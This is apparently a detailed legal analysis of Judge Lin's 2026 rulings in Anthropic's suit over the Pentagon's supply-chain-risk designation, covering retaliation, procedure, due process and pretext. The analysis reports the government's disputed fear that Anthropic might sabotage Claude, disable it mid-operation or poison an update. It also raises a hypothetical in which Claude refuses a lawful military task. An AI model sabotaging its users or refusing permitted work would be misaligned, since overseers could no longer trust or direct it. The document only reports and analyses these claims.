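At the July hearing, Lin tested the argument by asking Harlow about a hypothetical in which the government canceled the contracts of every defense contractor who had ever criticized the president, on the ground that such people could not be trusted. According to Parloff, Harlow said that *Pickering* would still apply and that the outcome would depend on the facts the government could present. He acknowledged that the Supreme Court had never recognized a bare dislike of criticism as a legitimate interest, but did not want to rule out an argument in a future case.

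Harlow was being careful, as government lawyers usually are with hypothetical questions. But Lin cited his reluctance against him in her opinion, as a sign of what could follow if the government were free to retaliate whenever it reported a loss of trust.

### Why Lin held that it did not apply

Lin's main reason was that *Pickering* covers what the government does as an employer or a customer, such as ending a contract or declining to award one. She held that the measures against Anthropic used "sovereign power", which the government has over everyone. Trump had barred the company from working with any federal agency, and Hegseth had ordered private businesses to stop dealing with it. The two men had also made a public example of Anthropic, which Lin took as an attempt to deter other companies.

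Harlow had conceded part of this, telling Lin that *Pickering* would not cover general regulation and that a ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and defense contractors would be closer to regulation than to contracting. He said the ban was no longer in the case. He also objected that "sovereign" was imprecise, since everything a government does is in some sense sovereign.

Anthropic's lawyer, Mongan, argued that supplying frontier AI to the military is nothing like being an employee. He said Lin could look at the procurement laws to see what the government does as an ordinary customer, and that the Department had not followed those laws.

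*Pickering* fits the formal designation better than it fits the other two measures, because Section 3252 lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from certain military purchases, as a customer might. Lin herself cited *Riley's American Heritage Farms v. Elsasser* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit applied *Pickering* to a school district that stopped taking field trips to a farm after its owner posted controversial tweets. A policy against buying from someone can therefore count as an exercise of contractual power.

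Lin avoided this difficulty by judging the three measures together, and she wrote that the government had conceded she should. In Parloff's notes on the hearing, Harlow appears to resist the idea, telling her that each official had different powers and that the defendants were "not a monolith". The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only a designation, so Lin's reasoning about a government-wide campaign does not apply easily to that case.

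### Why the result would have been the same

Lin also ruled that the government would lose under *Pickering*. The government argued that Anthropic could not turn a commercial disagreement into a matter of public concern by airing it in the press, and that the company was complaining about a "single contract". Lin answered that Anthropic was discussing what limits should apply to the government's use of frontier AI. She is surely right, because whether the military should use AI to watch Americans is a public question even if it comes up in a contract.

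In balancing the interests, she accepted that protecting military systems is a legitimate aim but held, as in March, that the measures went far beyond that aim. She added that the government had not acted as if it really feared sabotage. By the summer, for example, the White House had discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cybersecurity.

The argument about excessive breadth is very strong against the Presidential Directive and the contractor ban. It is much weaker against the designation, which covered only national security systems. For the designation, Lin had to rely on her findings that the Department had misunderstood the technology and had no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage. An appeals court that deferred more to the Department on those points could reach a different conclusion about the designation alone.

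### The Ninth Circuit's union case

Lin again had to distinguish *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, a Ninth Circuit decision that bound her. The executive order in that case ended collective bargaining at many agencies, and unions said Trump was punishing them for opposing him. The Ninth Circuit found that he would have issued the order even without any hostility toward them.

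The government could conclude from this that a president's rudeness about an opponent does not invalidate a decision he had other reasons to make. Lin relied on the same two distinctions as in March, that the hostility toward Anthropic was in the directives themselves and that the government had no legitimate security basis for such sweeping measures.

The first distinction is clear for the two posts but less clear for the designation, since the letter Hegseth signed uses the statute's dry language. Lin could still point to the Michael memo, which supplied the designation's reasoning and listed Anthropic's dealings with the press as part of the risk. Michael's complaints were therefore among the official grounds for the designation, unlike the hostile remarks in the union case, which came in material that accompanied the decision.

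Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment against most defendants on the First Amendment claim. The exceptions included the National Endowment for the Arts, the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board and the Executive Office of the President, because Anthropic conceded it had no evidence that they had carried out the measures. She did not decide Anthropic's separate claim that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint.

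### The compelled-speech argument

Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for speaking, not that the government was trying to make it say something. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a web designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because the sites would express a message she rejected. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, by Cornell law student Doğa Özden, applies that decision to Claude. Özden argued that Anthropic expresses its values when it writes Claude's constitution and trains a model on it, so forcing the company to build a model that would conduct mass surveillance would be like forcing the designer to build the website.

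The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made a related argument in a brief it filed with several other organizations. It said that requiring a company to remove a model's guardrails compels the company to express something different. Özden thought the brief relied too heavily on the idea that a model's answers are its developer's speech. If the government used the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic retrain Claude and hand over the weights, the government would be running the model. The model's answers might then no longer be Anthropic's speech, though an argument about training would still apply.

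Both versions have a factual problem. Anthropic's two restrictions were promises in a contract, so the company could have accepted the "all lawful uses" term without changing Claude. Harlow told Lin that the Department had never asked for a special model and wanted to use the existing one without outside limits. If so, the government was demanding permission to use the model that way, and the web designer's case is a poor comparison. The argument would be much stronger if Claude refused a lawful military task and the Department ordered Anthropic to train the refusal out of it.

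Özden also recognized that the argument could make AI harder to regulate. Courts would have to apply their most demanding test to laws about which values a developer may train into a model, even a law against training civilian robots to kill. He thought Anthropic could accept this because the regulations it has supported, such as California's transparency law for AI developers, do not dictate a model's values.

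## Whether the required steps were taken and the stated reason was real

Even if Anthropic's behavior had given the Department good reason to fear sabotage, Hegseth could still have broken the law by how he designated the company. Congress lets the Secretary use Section 3252 only after he completes certain steps. The Fifth Amendment may also require him to warn the company first, and the Administrative Procedure Act requires that the reason he gives be his real one. On August 27, Judge Lin ruled against the government on all three points.

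### The steps in Section 3252

An agency that wants to bar a contractor from federal work ordinarily has to warn the company and let it respond. Congress left those protections out of Section 3252. Lin thought this was because most of the suppliers Congress had in mind were foreign adversaries with no right to a hearing. Congress instead required the Secretary to consult his own officials, put his findings in writing and explain himself to congressional committees. Because the supplier gets no hearing, it depends on officials to take those steps seriously.

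The U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* allows the Secretary to exclude a supplier "only after" completing the required steps. The Department's regulations also specify who must assess the risk.

| Step | Required by | What the Department did |
|---|---|---|
| Consult procurement or other relevant officials | Section 3252 | Two senior officials wrote that they had done so |
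| Get a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence | Department regulations | Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it |
| Find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Section 3252 | Hegseth signed both findings without discussing any alternative |
| Send Congress a notice that discusses the alternatives and why they would not work | Section 3252 | Hegseth sent six identical letters with no such discussion |

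The consultation caused the government few problems. The under secretary for acquisition and the Department's chief information officer signed the joint recommendation, and Lin did not fault them for consulting too few people. They wrote that the chief information officer had provided the risk analysis, but the analysis they attached was Michael's.

Anthropic might also have had an argument that the designation was too broad. Section 3252 covers decisions officials make during particular purchases, such as rejecting a bid or refusing to approve a subcontractor. But Hegseth excluded Anthropic from all purchases for national security systems, with no end date. Lin did not base her ruling on this argument.

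### The negotiator as assessor

Michael had been negotiating with Amodei for three months when he wrote the risk analysis. The government relied on his statement that his office had taken over AI supply chain assessments. That arrangement makes some sense, because a research office probably knows more about AI models than an intelligence office. But agencies generally have to follow their own regulations until they change them, and Lin pointed out that Michael had not said that the Department had amended its regulation or that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable.

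The government has a better argument, based on the statute's history, that Lin did not discuss. Until December 2024, Section 3252 required the intelligence under secretary's assessment and a joint recommendation finding a "significant" risk. Congress then removed both requirements and left a duty to consult, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The regulation that Hegseth violated was therefore left over from a requirement that Congress had repealed 14 months earlier. He still had to follow it, but the repeal makes the violation look less serious.

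Michael's conflict of interest is harder to excuse. He knew the negotiations well, which was useful because the government's case depended on how Anthropic had behaved in them. But he had spent months arguing with the company, so he was badly placed to judge whether its stubbornness was a sign of hostility. Despite his office's expertise, he also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, which it had no means of doing. An assessor who had not taken part in the talks might have checked whether this was possible.

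### Less intrusive measures

When Congress loosened the rules in 2024, it still required officials to make a finding about less intrusive measures and explain that finding to Congress. An official can easily make the finding by copying the statute's words into a letter, but explaining it requires naming the alternatives and saying what is wrong with them.

The Department had several obvious alternatives. It could have ended its use of Claude through ordinary procurement, with the help Anthropic had offered. It could also have refused new versions, tested them more heavily, or kept Claude out of weapons systems while using it for office work. There may have been good reasons to reject them all. The government's lawyers later gave one, the difficulty of keeping Claude out of subcontractors' products, but nobody at the Department had written it down before Hegseth signed.

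Michael swore in his March 17 declaration that the Department had considered whether something less than exclusion and removal would be enough, but he gave no details. Lin inferred that Hegseth had recited the finding without really making it, which the Ninth Circuit has called "mere lip service" to a legal standard. Officials sometimes discuss options without recording them, so her inference is not the only possible one. But a record of those options belonged in the six letters to Congress, and Hamilton had conceded in March that the letters did not include one.

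### Whether the errors were harmless

By the summer, the government mainly defended the procedure by arguing that the errors had not affected the outcome. Its lawyers wrote that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action" and noted that Congress had not asked for more information. At the July 30 hearing, according to Parloff, Harlow said the Department would probably correct any procedural oversights and reach the same decision. He wanted Lin to send the matter back to the Department and leave the designation in force in the meantime.

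In the Ninth Circuit, an agency's error is harmless only if it "clearly had no bearing" on the procedure or the decision. Lin would not assume that Hegseth would have ignored better information, or that Congress would have stayed silent if he had briefed it properly. This seems right. The most alarming danger in the memo Hegseth relied on was that Anthropic could reach a model already running on military systems, and he might have learned from a proper assessment that it could not.

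The government's argument also weakened its defense against the claim that its stated reason was a pretext. If Hegseth was so committed that no assessment could have changed his mind, the assessment was probably not why he acted.

Lin decided to vacate (cancel) the designation and issue a permanent injunction. She had held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk. If the only problem had been missing paperwork, leaving the designation in force might have made sense. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had by then blocked the designation for more than five months, and the government had not identified any resulting harm to national security. Lin refused the government's request for a seven-day delay.

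### What Anthropic lost

The Fifth Amendment protects a company only if the government has taken away its "liberty" or "property". Under the "stigma-plus" test, a company whose reputation was damaged must also show that it lost a legal right, or that the stigma was bad enough to shut it out of its trade.

The idea comes from *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971). A police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor stores that named a woman and forbade selling her alcohol. The notices humiliated her and took away a right that other residents had, so the Supreme Court held that she should have had a chance to object first. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Court explained that the ban on sales had been essential to that result.

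In March, Lin reasoned that the measures broadly shut Anthropic out of its field, even though it had private customers. In August, she relied on a simpler theory that doesn't depend on Anthropic's remaining business. She reasoned that the government had both labeled Anthropic an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work on the same terms as everyone else.

The government argued that the label had not hurt Anthropic, citing reports from April and June that the company's revenue was growing. Lin gave these reports little weight because the growth came after her injunction. She also rejected the argument that some agencies had been slow to carry out the President's order, because the question was what the order prohibited.

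Lin overstated the designation's scope when she wrote that it made Anthropic permanently ineligible to be a defense contractor. It covered only work on national security systems. That narrower exclusion is probably enough for the claim, because D.C. Circuit precedent requires only a formal exclusion from some category of future government contracts.

### Why notice normally comes first

Lin used the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide what procedure the government owed Anthropic. Under that test, a court weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedure would reduce that risk, and the government's reasons for avoiding the extra procedure. Notice is most useful before officials have committed themselves and customers have heard the accusation. Here, it could have prevented a mistake, because Anthropic could have told Michael how Claude reaches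 military systems.

The government could point out that Hegseth warned Anthropic on February 24 what he would do and when. But he gave the company only one way to avoid the designation, which was to accept the contract term. He said nothing about sabotage, so Anthropic had no accusation to answer.

Courts excuse a lack of notice when a warning would defeat the purpose of acting. A terrorist group, for example, could move its money if it knew the Treasury was about to freeze it. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without notice, partly because a warning could have given someone time to move, destroy or hide it. The government could similarly argue that a hostile supplier with access to a live military system might sabotage the system after learning that it was about to lose the contract.

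The argument fits the facts badly. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days' warning, then announced that the Department would keep using Claude for up to six months. Anthropic also had no access to the live systems, and the Department decided when to install new versions, so it had time to hear from the company first.

The government also argued that review afterward was enough. Hegseth's letter gave Anthropic 30 days to ask the Department to reconsider, and the company could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act or for breach of contract. But the letter omitted the factual basis for the designation, which Anthropic first saw on March 17, when 13 of the 30 days had passed. A court that cancels a designation cannot easily bring back customers who left in the meantime. Neither the Presidential Directive nor the Hegseth Directive came with an agency procedure for reconsideration.

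Finally, the government's lawyers argued that Section 3252 satisfies due process because it lets the Secretary limit what he discloses. To do that, he must first find in writing that disclosing the information would be riskier than withholding it. Lin saw no evidence that secrecy had prevented the Department from warning Anthropic, and the government had filed its whole record on the public docket. She also held that officials who follow a statute still have to follow the Constitution. She accepted that the Department could often use Section 3252 without notice, for example against a foreign company with no due process rights or in a real emergency.

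By contrast, Section 4713, the other statute Hegseth invoked, ordinarily entitles a supplier to notice of the recommendation against it and 30 days to respond, and the agency must consider the response before it decides.

### The *Hesai* ruling

Nine days before Lin ruled, the D.C. Circuit decided a similar dispute against the Department. The Secretary had put Hesai, a Chinese company that makes light-based distance sensors (lidar), on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for certain federal contracts, grants and loans. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel that the Secretary should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it.

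The government made several arguments in *Hesai* that resemble its arguments against Anthropic. It said that Hesai had not named a contract it wanted and could not get. The panel answered that losing the right to compete is the injury, even if the company has no particular contract in mind. The government also cited national security. The panel replied that national security can justify withholding classified material, but that delaying notice requires a "particularized" explanation of the harm notice would do.

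The Secretary's explanation was that a company with advance notice might hide its ties to a foreign government, for instance by moving assets into new entities. But Garcia pointed out that Hesai, which was being listed for the second time, already knew the Department was interested in it, and that the Secretary had not explained what more it would try to hide after another warning. Anthropic was in much the same position after Hegseth's ultimatum.

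The panel also refused to treat the error as harmless. The government said Hesai had not identified any evidence it would have submitted, but the panel would not assume that a response would have made no difference. Anthropic had a better claim than Hesai on this point because it could identify a mistake it would have corrected.

Lin wrote that there was "no principled basis" for treating the Section 3252 designation differently and that the government had not suggested one. One possible difference is that Claude was running inside classified military systems, where an untrustworthy supplier is a more immediate danger, while most of Hesai's sensors go into driver-assistance systems and self-driving vehicles. But to use that distinction, the government would have needed some evidence that Anthropic could do harm in the time it took to hear the company's response.

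*Hesai* has limits as a precedent for Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit left Hesai's designation in place while the Secretary gave it the process it was due, so the ruling by itself would not have canceled Anthropic's designation. The same court had also rejected a due process claim from the drone maker DJI on August 14 (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*). DJI, which was on the same list, had argued only that the label shut it out of its trade. Hesai relied on its formal loss of eligibility, as Lin did for Anthropic in August, so her August reasoning is safer than her March reasoning.

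Anthropic raised due process in its D.C. Circuit case too, but the panel upheld the Section 4713 designation on September 25.

### The order of events

Courts usually accept the reason an official gives for a decision, even if politics also played a part. The main exception is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The commerce secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question long before he gave that reason, and had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court held that his stated reason was not genuine.

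The dates in Anthropic's case raise a similar suspicion:

- **February 24:** Hegseth threatens to designate Anthropic, or to use the Defense Production Act against it, unless it accepts "all lawful uses" by February 27.
- **February 26:** Amodei refuses publicly. A private vendor's report on Anthropic bears the same date.
- **February 27, a Friday:** Trump orders agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth directs the Department to designate Anthropic and writes, "This decision is final."
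- **March 2, the following Monday:** Michael completes the risk analysis.
- **March 3:** Hegseth signs the designation and writes to Congress.
- **March 4:** Michael tells Amodei that they are "very close" to an agreement. Anthropic receives the designation letters.
- **March 5:** The Department's chief information officer orders officials to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and the analysis supporting it was ready the following Monday. He had told his officials to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk rather than asking them to consider whether it was one. Lin inferred that they had produced the record to justify a decision he had already made.

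The government replied that an official may start with a preference, citing *Biden v. Texas* (2022). In that case, the Biden administration had ended a policy that made some asylum seekers wait in Mexico while immigration courts handled their cases. A judge set that decision aside, and the secretary of homeland security reconsidered and ended the policy again. The Supreme Court upheld the second decision even though his preference was well known. The principle is sensible because elected governments take office with policies they expect officials to carry out.

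Lin distinguished *Biden v. Texas* mainly by the time involved. The department in that case spent six weeks on its second decision about a question it had already studied, whereas Michael produced his analysis in one business day.

That Michael wrote the four pages over a weekend does not prove much by itself, because he had been dealing with Anthropic since at least December and may already have believed what he wrote. The government's main difficulty was that it had no earlier document showing that anyone at the Department believed it, since Lin had found that the vendor's report did not support the risks Michael described.

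Lin also relied on the missing steps and on the government's changing explanation. The explanation began to change in March, when Michael stopped warning of a shutdown during an operation and discussed only updates. The Supreme Court had said in *Biden v. Texas* that a closed mind is not enough to show pretext, and that the census case had involved an "accumulation of unusual circumstances". Lin thought Anthropic's case also involved such an accumulation.

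### The threat to compel supply

Some of the government's conduct also seemed inconsistent with a fear of sabotage. On February 24, Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act as an alternative to the designation. This 1950 law lets the President require companies to fill orders for national defense. Lin wrote that using it would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation meant it was a threat.

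The threat to use the Act makes much more sense as a way to get the contract term than as a response to a fear of sabotage. The military can need a product and distrust the company that makes it, as the government's lawyers had argued in March. But the Act would have forced Anthropic to keep supplying Claude on terms it had rejected. If Hegseth believed that an unhappy Anthropic might sabotage its next model, forcing it to deliver one would have increased the danger.

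The government might say that it came to fear sabotage only after February 24, since Michael described a risk that grew over time. But the meeting at which Anthropic supposedly asked for an approval role was in December. Mongan told Lin that Anthropic had also met with Hegseth in person and assured him that it had no interest in interfering with military operations. The main change between the threat and the designation was Amodei's public refusal, and if that was what made Anthropic dangerous, the government was relying on speech.

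### Six more months of Claude

The Department's decision to keep using Claude is weaker evidence of pretext, because a military can rarely remove a product overnight once it has built it into its systems. Abrupt removal might have endangered the troops Hegseth said he was protecting. The Department planned to finish removing Claude on September 30, about four weeks after the original 180 days would have ended.

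The six-month delay also fits the government's later theory reasonably well. If the danger was a poisoned update, the Department could keep the version it had already tested and refuse the next one. The delay is hard to reconcile with Michael's original theory, because an official who thought Anthropic might shut Claude off during a battle would be unlikely to insult the company publicly and then depend on it for another six months. In the March opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin used the delay mainly to show that there had been no emergency, which is the more convincing use.

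### The "very close" email

Michael's email of March 4 is much harder to explain. He had reviewed Amodei's latest draft with the Department's lawyers and appears to have attached new contract language. He wrote that he hoped it would work because he was "running out of time". When he sent the email, Hegseth had already signed the designation, but Anthropic had not yet received it. Two days earlier, Michael had described the risk Anthropic posed as "fully mature".

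The continued negotiations gave the government a reasonable argument that it was not punishing speech, but they made it harder to show that its stated reason was not a pretext. An official who feared that a company would secretly corrupt its models would have stopped negotiating with it.

The best innocent explanation is probably that Michael thought a signed agreement would restore enough trust for Hegseth to withdraw the designation. Trust can sometimes be repaired after a serious breach, but new contract language would not stop a saboteur, and the government told Lin that its concern did not depend on the Department's rights under the contract. If the Department used the designation to pressure Anthropic during the negotiation, it used Section 3252 for a purpose Congress had not authorized.

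The email was not in the administrative record, and courts reviewing an agency's decision normally look only at that record. Lin considered the email under an exception for evidence of bad faith. She said she would have found the designation arbitrary even without the email.

### The talks about Mythos

On April 7, less than two weeks after the preliminary injunction, Anthropic announced a project to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access to the model. Amodei met with senior White House officials on April 17 and had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" discussions about working together. News outlets reported around that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos and that NASA and the National Security Agency had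 begun deploying it.

The National Security Agency is the most awkward of these agencies for the government, because it is part of the Department of War and handles some of the country's most sensitive intelligence.

Before the July hearing, Lin asked whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude. Harlow objected that the answer might reveal confidential information about national security tools and that anything after the designation was outside the record. Lin suggested that what people do afterward can help show what they intended. According to Parloff, Harlow said he was not authorized to give a substantive answer that day and asked for a week to prepare one. Mongan said the evidence was relevant but did not want it to delay a judgment. In her August opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin noted that the government had submitted nothing to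 explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

Harlow had a point about timing. The talks took place while Lin's injunction was in force, and many of the officials involved worked outside the Department. Those officials may have decided that Mythos was too useful to refuse, or that Hegseth had been wrong. In either case, the talks would be weak evidence of what Hegseth believed on March 3. Lin used the talks against the government when she weighed its security interests under the First Amendment, but not as a reason for finding pretext under the Administrative Procedure Act.

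The government was also not in a strong position to insist on the original record, because it had added two declarations by Michael, both signed after Anthropic sued, to give what it called a "fuller explanation" of the Department's reasoning.

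## Whether the February 27 posts had legal force, and what harm they did

Michael's declarations could not help the government justify the February 27 posts, because Trump and Hegseth published the posts before Michael had finished his analysis. The government's lawyers argued that Hegseth's post needed no justification because it had no legal force. They said that only the March 3 designation had legal force, and that it excluded Anthropic from national security systems but did not affect its other business. If Lin agreed, the contractor ban would no longer be at issue in the case, and much of the damage to Anthropic would have come from people misreading a post on X.

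The lawyers could not say the same about Trump's post, because they had defended it as an exercise of his constitutional power over federal agencies, and agencies began obeying it within hours.

### What Hamilton said about the ban

At the March 24 hearing, Lin asked Hamilton to confirm that the ban on commercial activity with Anthropic had "no legal effect at all". He answered, "Correct." He also said that "no entity would face liability for noncompliance with the post" and that the ban did not reflect the Department's "immediate intent". When Lin asked why Hegseth had written it, Hamilton replied, "I don't know." Law & Crime's *'I find that pretty surprising'* (2026) reports the exchange.

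Hamilton wanted Lin to read the ban together with the sentence before it, in which Hegseth directed the Department to designate Anthropic. But the designation does not explain the ban, because a designation under Section 3252 cannot stop contractors from doing unrelated business with a supplier. Hamilton accepted this, telling Lin he was "not aware of any authorities" that would let the Department bar contractors from using Anthropic for other work, according to Courthouse News' *Feds say Hegseth tweet about Anthropic was not a final agency action*.

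Mongan welcomed the concession but said it came too late. Millions of people had seen Hegseth's post, and few would follow the lawsuit. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026), a spectator's account of the hearing, he asked for "authoritative clarity" for people who have accounts on X but not on PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system. Hamilton said the Department had already clarified its position in a letter to Anthropic and in its court filings. But the Section 3252 letter did not mention the post, and Hegseth never withdrew the ban.

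All Rise News reported that Lin asked what would stop the Department from changing its mind. The government would not agree to an order blocking the ban, because the Department was "continuing to assess the situation" and would "take action as needed". Government lawyers have ordinary reasons to avoid such agreements, since an official who violates an injunction can be held in contempt. Still, if the ban had no force and the Department did not plan to use it, an order against it would have made very little difference to the Department. In her March opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin took the refusal as a sign that the government wanted to remain able to enforce the ban, and she found the threat to Anthropic immediate enough for an injunction.

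### Why the ban was a final agency action

Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an agency's action is final, and so open to review under the Administrative Procedure Act, if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The finality requirement keeps judges from ruling on drafts and proposals that an agency may still abandon.

The ban easily met the first condition. Hegseth runs the Department, and he wrote that the decision was final. Lin added that the government's lawyers had stressed Hegseth's commitment when arguing that the procedural errors were harmless.

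The second condition was harder to meet. In the summer the government conceded that no statute authorized the ban. Instead of defending it, the government argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he had no power to order it. In her August opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin replied that this argument would defeat the purpose of judicial review, because an agency could protect an unlawful order from challenge by pointing out that it was unlawful. The most blatant abuses would then be the hardest to challenge.

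Lin still had to identify legal consequences. She reasoned that the ban, on its face, put every company that dealt with both Anthropic and the military in violation from February 27 until her injunction. The Department could also enforce the ban without admitting it. The Supreme Court recognized in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government has broad freedom to choose its suppliers, so officials could stop awarding contracts to companies that kept using Claude.

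Hegseth's use of social media didn't matter either. In *CropLife America v. EPA* (2003), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a press release in which the Environmental Protection Agency said it would not consider certain studies on human subjects when judging pesticides. The court treated the announcement as a binding rule because pesticide makers could no longer rely on those studies.

One objection is that a contractor's fear of losing future business is a practical consequence, not a legal one. The government had also told Lin that it would not enforce the ban, whereas the EPA meant to apply its policy. But Hamilton gave that assurance 25 days after the post, and the government would not let Lin make it binding. A contractor had good reason to take the Secretary's order more seriously than a lawyer's later explanation of it.

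Once Lin held that the ban was final, the government's concession about the missing authority decided the claim. She called it "a close call" whether the rest of the post, which directed the Department to make the designation, was also a final action. She left the question open because she held that the designation was unlawful either way.

### A software firm that uses Claude for billing

Consider a firm that sells office software to the military and uses Claude only to prepare its own bills.

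Under Hegseth's post, the firm would have had to stop using Claude immediately, because it supplies the military and paying for Claude is "commercial activity with Anthropic". Hegseth gave the Department up to six months to replace Claude but gave contractors no time. Hamilton later said that a similar company, which sold toilet paper to the military and used Claude elsewhere in its business, would be fine. But an owner who had read only the post would have had to choose between changing the billing software and risking a military contract, and most would probably have changed the software.

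The Section 3252 designation does not stop the firm from using Claude for billing, even if some of the bills go to the Department. The regulations cover technology that goes into a national security system, but not equipment a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract", which presumably includes its billing tools. But if the firm builds Claude into office software that it sells for one of those systems, Anthropic would be supplying part of the system, and the Department could exclude it.

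The Department's instructions made this distinction less clear. In a March 5 memorandum, its chief information officer wrote that the prohibition applied to all contracts with companies in the defense industry and should go into current and future contracts. A small firm's lawyer might reasonably have advised the firm to stop using Claude altogether.

After Lin's August 27 ruling, neither the ban nor the Section 3252 designation restricts the firm. It can keep using Claude for billing, but the Department may still use Section 4713 to exclude Claude from products the Department buys, because the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under that section.

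### How the agencies carried out Trump's order

Trump's order had immediate effects. On February 27 the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its platform for offering AI to other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model. State Department staff received an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", which cited the president as the reason ("[p]er POTUS"). The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

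Anthropic challenged these steps under Section 558(b) of the Administrative Procedure Act, which bars agencies from imposing sanctions or issuing orders without legal authority. The government's lawyers replied that the agencies were "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping, choosing amongst optional AI models".

Lin held that the agencies' decisions were final orders because Anthropic lost them as customers and could not seek new business from them. The agencies acted within days of one another and said they were following the President. An agency that had instead compared several models and preferred another one would have a good defense, because agencies often change software and a supplier that loses a customer has not been sanctioned.

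She ruled for Anthropic on this claim against nine agencies, including the Department of War, the Treasury and the State Department. She ruled for the government on five others, including NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had suspended access only "until further guidance is received". The distinction looks weak in some cases. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission had instructions to make sure that nobody could see or use Claude on its website, which suggests a fairly final decision.

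The five agencies gained little from this, since Lin still ruled against them on Anthropic's First Amendment and due process claims.

### The claim the government won

Anthropic also argued that Trump's order was *ultra vires*, or beyond his legal powers. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Anthropic said Trump similarly had no authority to make every agency stop using one company's products.

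Lin ruled for the government. Anthropic had cited four procurement statutes as examples of the rules on excluding contractors but had not brought a claim that Trump violated any of them. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), an allegation that a president exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. Anthropic therefore had to show that Trump had clearly gone beyond whatever authority the Constitution itself gives him. Lin found that Anthropic's brief references to the statutes and to Congress's power over spending did not show this.

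The ruling is a limited success for the government's argument that the President needed no statute to direct the agencies. Lin held that Anthropic had not proved its case and did not say how far a president's power over purchasing extends. A president who ordered agencies to drop a supplier for reasons unrelated to its speech would be in a much stronger position than Trump was.

Lin also rejected the government's argument that she could not issue a declaratory judgment against the President. She answered that he was not a defendant and that Anthropic wanted her to stop the agencies from carrying out his order. She could do that on First Amendment and due process grounds without deciding the full extent of his powers.

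### How much business Anthropic stood to lose

Anthropic's evidence of financial harm came from sworn statements by its own executives. Before the posts, it had expected several hundred million dollars in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026. That revenue had grown fourfold between December 2025 and the end of January.

After the posts, more than one hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, expressing what one executive called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". Some customers left. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to military systems. Other customers asked for shorter contracts or the right to cancel unilaterally.

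Anthropic projected that if the measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected with the Department. It estimated the total loss at "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. The company had an interest in a high estimate, but the government offered no figure of its own.

The wider range Anthropic's chief financial officer gave in March depended on how broadly customers interpreted the measures, which suggests that much of the possible loss came from uncertainty about the contractor ban. Trade associations told Lin that their members did not know whether they could keep offering Claude alongside other models to customers with no connection to defense. Hegseth's post appeared to prohibit this, although the designation did not.

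The estimate supports the government's claim that the formal designation, correctly understood, did limited damage. But it also helps Anthropic, because it shows why the post's legal status mattered so little to Anthropic's customers. A company deciding whether to renew a contract with Anthropic had to consider what the Department might do, whatever its lawyers thought the post meant.

Besides Anthropic's revenue growth, the government pointed out that its valuation had risen, that it still had its federal contracts and that it "continues to speak freely". Lin again attributed this to her injunction. Anthropic's good results while a court is blocking the measures are weak evidence of what would happen if the court stopped blocking them. Anthropic could also grow quickly and still earn billions of dollars less than it would have without the measures.

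The growth figures help the government more than Lin allowed, because her injunction never covered the Section 4713 designation. Anthropic was growing while that formal exclusion from military work remained in force. This makes it hard to believe that a designation alone would cripple the company. It also fits the D.C. Circuit's April description of the financial risk as "relatively contained", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

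But Anthropic did not have to show that it would collapse. As in March, Lin found that the constitutional violations were enough, so the financial projections only added to the case for a permanent injunction. She also found that the government could not avoid an injunction by saying it had stopped enforcing the measures. Under *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), it had to be "absolutely clear" that the conduct would not recur, and the government was still defending most of what it had done.

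The government's last argument was that canceling the designation and the Hegseth Directive would be enough without an injunction. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court had said that a court should not add an injunction when a less drastic remedy, such as canceling the agency's action, fully repairs the harm. Lin replied that canceling the Department's actions would leave Trump's order in place, and other agencies could resume carrying it out.

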